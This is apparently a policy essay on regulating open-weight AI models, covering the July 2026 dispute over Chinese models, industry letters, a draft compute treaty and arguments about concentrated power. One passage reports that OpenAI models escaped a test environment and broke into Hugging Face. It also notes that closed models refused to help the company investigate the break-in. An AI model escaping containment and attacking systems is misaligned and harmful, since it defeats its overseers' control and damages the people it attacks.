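Weights fit these cases awkwardly. A programmer can read source code, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers, and those numbers come from a training process rather than a person. On the other hand, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publish them so that others can check their results. A government would probably do best to rely on *Corley* and argue that its rule regulates what a dangerous model does. That argument would favour a narrow rule based on tests over a broad one for all large models.

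In cases about film censorship, a form of speech licensing, the Supreme Court required that censors decide quickly and that applicants have prompt access to a judge. The letter that shut off Anthropic's models came without warning and gave no specific reasons, so a licensing system for weights would need a better procedure.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the debate turned to models that were already public or about to be. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, accused the company of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as writing that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge,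 according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Americans need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. Axios reports that officials had also considered restrictions based on supply-chain security, an official warning against Chinese models, and an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach.

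On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270. The companies concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can examine open models for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They want unlawful extraction from closed models to be handled through laws against theft rather than broad limits on distillation.

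Many signatories make money from open models by selling chips, renting out servers or building products on them. That doesn't make them wrong, and they had a recent example to support them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that Hugging Face first tried to investigate a break-in at the company with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

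OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and regarded open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but thought it would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

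Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and would have to include Chinese models to be effective. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce.

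Two of Amodei's measures act on training and one on release, so none depends on recalling files. They would also burden Anthropic's competitors, though the testing rule would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails testing, whereas MacCarthy wants to ban any model that fails its safety assessment.

The threats led to little public action. By early August the administration had left open models out of its review framework, and Axios described its plans for Chinese ones as "far from resolved". Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* cites an official who said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions to the list since October 2025. Freifeld (2026) reported in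 June that at least 75 Chinese entities, including some AI developers, were slated for listing but that the Commerce Department had not published the names. After the security agencies' accusations in September, Zhou wrote that Washington was still not banning Chinese open-weight models.

In October, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by three researchers at the Manhattan Institute, proposed giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This could draw users away from Chinese models, but only by adding American models to the stock of open-weight models.

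### What a ban in one country would change elsewhere

If the United States banned the use of Kimi K3, American cloud companies would stop hosting it and most American businesses would drop it. But a company in Brazil could keep using its copy, and so could a criminal in Ohio who ignored the ban.

MacCarthy thinks people underestimate such a ban. Few people can get or run a large model without help from a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and both are subject to American law. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder to find in other countries too. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun laws, which governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison holds better for K3, which needs an expensive server, than for a 60-gigabyte model that anyone can share on a portable drive. Chinese sites and foreign hosts would remain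 available in either case, and MacCarthy agrees that dealing with them would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

Liability for hosts has similar limits. It binds companies that a court can find, and a host can check which models it offers, but it cannot as easily check what a customer runs on a rented machine. Liability might encourage safer services, since a host that has to pay for breaches has a reason to add filters and watch for abuse. But if it applied only to Chinese models, hosts could avoid it by switching to an equally risky American one. If it made hosting too expensive, customers might move to foreign hosts with fewer checks.

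Outside the United States, an American ban might mainly affect future releases. It would remove one of Z.ai's reasons for publishing weights, which was to reach American customers. An Entity List designation could also make it harder for a developer to get chips and train its next model, which would affect users everywhere. But Beijing might respond by supporting open releases more strongly, and developers would still have customers in the rest of the world.

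Restricting American open models would probably do less. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models.

### A treaty on training runs and chips

Some people want the countries that produce AI models to agree on limits, as countries did for CFCs. On 28 July, the day after Amodei's statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Their letter did not propose a limit.

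Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty they published to accompany it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that an international agency monitors.

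The two limits work together because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not easily carry out a forbidden run. At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ operations. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times that many operations and Kimi K3 about nineteen times, so no one could legally train a successor to either from scratch on the same scale.

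The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onward. The drafters consider this feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the kind used in most AI chips. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could start with these suppliers and follow the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Phone chips would be easy to exclude because they lack the large amounts of high-speed memory found in AI chips.

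Under the draft treaty, members could generally sell AI chips to each other but not to countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, to give them a reason to join. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw with factories that would run for much longer. If monitoring proved impossible, the drafters' fallback would be to stop making AI chips altogether, which would mean giving up all their harmless uses too.

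The draft treaty does not try to recall published weights, much as the ozone negotiators did not try to recall the gas in refrigerators. People could keep using existing models, within the limits on chips and further training. A private copy of K3 on 32 H100s would have to move to a monitored facility, as would one on a server with eight B300s, each more than twice as fast as an H100. A compressed version running on two desktop workstations would stay under the limit. Fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals would also fall far below any training threshold.

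This gap is serious for anyone worried mainly about fraud or pathogens. It is tolerable for Yudkowsky and Soares because they are worried about models that do not exist yet. Critics who don't share their expectation of disaster make the more basic objection that the limit is so low it would end most frontier development, along with the medical and scientific benefits people hope to get from it.

A limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The drafters would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Inspectors can count servers, but they would find it very hard to check what a few programmers were working on. Trying to do so would interfere with free inquiry far more than closing a chemical plant did.

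The politics would be difficult too. The United States currently tries to keep advanced chips out of China, and Amodei wants it to try harder, whereas the treaty would offer China monitored chips as a reward for joining. Members would also have to decide how to respond to a country that stayed out and built a large data centre. The draft allows them to take protective action, which in the extreme could mean an attack. The Montreal Protocol never needed such a provision, because its members could tolerate some cheating while they looked for the source. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single forbidden training run could kill everyone, so their treaty would have to prevent every one.

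## The case against relying on a few developers

DuPont held half of the American allowances for the main CFCs, but nobody seems to have worried that this gave it power beyond the supply of refrigerants. Governments could let production shrink to fewer plants because those were easier to inspect. Control over advanced AI, by contrast, might give a company influence over what people can find out, build or defend themselves against. Many supporters of open-weight models therefore think having only a few developers is dangerous in itself, and see publishing weights as the remedy.

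The market gives them some reason to worry. Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of hosted models in working products, Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). (Kostanyan works for Reflection AI, which has an interest in the alternative.)

The supporters' case has four premises:

- By controlling advanced AI, a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, could gain dangerous power over everyone else.
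- Publishing weights spreads that power.
- Restricting publication pushes people towards models that nobody supervises.
- Governments and leading companies have interests that make them poor guardians.

If all four are true, a policy that depends on there being few developers reduces one danger by increasing another.

### What supporters want open weights for

On 12 June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day* (2026), a note on European dependence. It treats the order as the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared and compares it to Adobe's suspension of services in Venezuela in 2019, after an American executive order. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart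 as Gabriel Attal, the French centrist presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. The order would not have interrupted service at a bank in Lyon running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

Other supporters want models that no large company would bother to build. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for the Māori language. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even where there is no phone signal, because the model runs on the phone.

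In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) argues that people living under authoritarian rule need open-weight models. Someone planning a protest in Iran can't safely ask a hosted model for help, because the company can read the request and a government can later demand it. Many people also lack a bank card the company will accept. Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation. These activists have made virtual museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

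Safety researchers outside the companies need weights for work that a hosted service rarely allows, such as examining how a model reaches its answers. The TamperBench researchers could test whether the safeguards of 21 models survived alteration because they had the weights. But studying an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 reveals only a limited amount about a closed model such as Claude Fable. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also warns that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems.

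The best evidence on defence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Fortune (2026) reports that those closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Truth on the Market, the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that because the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

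### Whether publishing weights spreads power

Publishing weights lets more people use and alter a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Many of these developers presumably adapt models that larger companies trained.

Releasing a model's weights does much less to spread the ability to make the next model than the ability to use the current one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without selling them off or handing them to the state. In such a commons, a defined group sets its own rules for who may use the resource and who must help maintain it. An open-weight model has no such group. Anyone may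 copy it, but users don't decide what the developer trains next or whether it publishes the result.

Garrido-Merchán divides AI into five layers: energy, computing hardware, data, models, and the shared benchmarks and software that people use to build and judge them. People who use an open layer still depend on whoever controls the others, so open weights are only an "entry condition" for a commons. This conclusion is an informed judgement based on a reading of published cases and on Garrido-Merchán's own ratings of how developed each institution is.

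Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer GPUs. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply, which makes it cheaper for a country to use someone else's model but does not enable the country to train its own.

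Exceptions include BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that an open scientific collaboration built using a public supercomputer, and a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code. But Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many weights as BLOOM. Public programmes in Europe and the United States now pool computing power for researchers, although officials rather than users decide who gets it.

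Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so even the main site for downloading open weights now belongs to the leading designer of AI chips.

A country that adopts an open-weight model can also become dependent on the hardware and software used with it. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares such arrangements with China's earlier sales of telecoms equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. Dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because switching models takes little work and Southeast Asian developers deliberately build on both American and Chinese ones. It could deepen as more engineers learn one family of models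 and build software for it.

For people living under authoritarian rule, the effect of open weights depends on the country. The Chinese state has its own models, so published weights give its critics a technology it already has. A poorer dictatorship might get a surveillance tool that it could never have trained. It could also run thousands of copies, while an activist with a laptop runs one small model. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need.

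Publishing weights therefore spreads power over existing models. It protects users from losing a model they already have, but a developer can still refuse them the next one. The June order showed that this protection is worth having, but it falls well short of dispersing control over AI.

### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unauthorised tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might not fall much.

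Its evidence is thin. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that people will evade controls on chips, but that sum is less than half a percent of what China's four largest technology companies spent on AI that year. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were ignoring a workplace rule about tools that anyone could open in a browser, and they could not have used a model that no developer had released.

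People who run downloaded weights are also out of sight already. Suppose 1,000 people run a published model on their own machines and 20 of them intend harm. A ban leads 900 to give up or switch to a hosted service, and the 100 who continue include 15 of the 20. Unsupervised use has fallen by 90% and the number of malicious unsupervised users by a quarter. The ban mostly affected people who intended no harm, but those who continued are no harder to monitor than before.

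The result is different if most people had been using the model through a hosting company. Suppose 10,000 customers use Kimi K3 through American cloud companies. If the government bans hosting it and a tenth of them move to foreign hosts with fewer checks, 1,000 more people are beyond the reach of American regulators. The displacement argument is therefore persuasive against banning models that are already public, but weak against blocking a release, because users would have no copy to move to unless someone stole one or another developer published an equivalent model.

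*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes only a conditional claim. It acknowledges that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and predicts that cheap access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where someone can audit their activity. It also draws a lesson from the Montreal Protocol about phasing in stricter standards rather than closing plants. The treaty tolerated a transition while new production met those standards, and governments could likewise let old AI chips run while requiring controls in new ones.

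### Whether governments and companies are good guardians

The June order weakens the case for government control. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself, which President Trump has called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding about a narrow technical vulnerability. The letter was so vague that outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, and a government could use the same letter to punish a company.

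Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so each could gain from a ban on free competitors. Truth on the Market says a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected market. But Google and OpenAI signed the July industry letter supporting open weights, and Anthropic says it opposes a ban, so Gladstein goes too far in accusing the top companies of trying to stop open-weight models.

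One objection is that free models could concentrate power in the state. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, predicts that they will discourage investment in frontier models until the state has to provide AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market replies that private companies already supply free software and make money from what they build around it. Linux, for example, copied many functions of Windows and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. But new versions of Linux never required training runs costing tens of millions of dollars, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

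The people who publish weights have a stake in the outcome too. When Moonshot's managers released Kimi K3, they decided for everyone, including people who might suffer from its misuse and had no say. No court can reverse that decision. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that a model's creators also decide which values to train into it, what to release and when.

The supply of strong open-weight models also depends heavily on one government. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a system that would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. A European company that adopts Chinese models to escape American orders therefore depends on Beijing's permission instead of Washington's, at least for future releases.

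Distrust of the few developers is a good reason to limit what they can do and require them to explain their decisions, but it doesn't by itself show that publishing a particular model is safe.

### Hosted access and narrower rules

Most people who lack access to AI could get it through a hosted service, and governments could subsidise it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects that "democratization" in this sense means permission to use a system that its owner still controls. The owner's control matters little to a student who wants help with statistics, but a great deal to Gladstein's activist or to a hospital whose supplier might receive an order from a foreign government. Safety researchers are somewhere in between, because a company could give them access to the weights on its own premises but could also refuse its critics.

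Publishing a model's weights also gives attackers whatever it gives defenders. Hugging Face might not have needed an open-weight model if Anthropic had approved it in advance for a version with fewer safeguards, as it did for the partners who received Mythos 5. This works only for organisations that apply before they are attacked, and those organisations would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Truth on the Market adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and suggests local models for detecting fraudulent emails and reviewing logs. Those tasks probably don't require a model that can also build sophisticated attacks.

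Rules that apply only to the most capable models are attractive because they would not affect the Māori speech models, the cassava app or most academic research. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from the mandatory tests he wants. Such rules would disadvantage people who need to run the newest models on their own machines, including some security teams and governments that want full independence from foreign suppliers.

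Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal and strongly favours open weights, accepts that a government might occasionally have to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes requiring clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country.

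### Where the two sides part

Despite their public quarrel, Buytaert and Amodei both value harmless open models, and both would let evidence of danger count against a release. They disagree about who has to produce that evidence. Buytaert would normally allow publication unless a government can show catastrophic danger, whereas Amodei wants models tested before release. If a test is inconclusive, the developer could publish under Buytaert's rule but not under a cautious version of Amodei's.

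How much this matters depends on how harmful the most capable published model could be. In July 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the catastrophic threshold, but thought one eventually would. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Better tests of altered models could narrow this disagreement, particularly if they measured what a novice can do with a model's help instead of how the model scores on questions.

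The two sides also expect defences to improve at different speeds, partly because they have different attacks in mind. Supporters of open weights tend to focus on software, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it within days. Amodei focuses on biology, where he expects defences to take years to prepare. Both could be right, and a single rule for all dangerous capabilities would then be too strict for software or too lax for biology.

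Evidence about models will not settle how far anyone can hold concentrated power to account. Amodei fears concentrated power too. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. He trusts testing and chip controls more than most supporters of open weights do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that governments could misuse controls built into chips to suppress research or favour certain companies. It proposes requiring several parties to sign before anyone can restrict a chip, with public logs, independent audits and rules that expire unless renewed.

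People who expect safeguards like these to work can accept a world with few developers and few published frontier models, but those who expect them to fail have a reason to want weights published early, while developers are still free to do it. Neither today's government nor a future one could recall the published files, which is the main reason people who fear a future government want them published.
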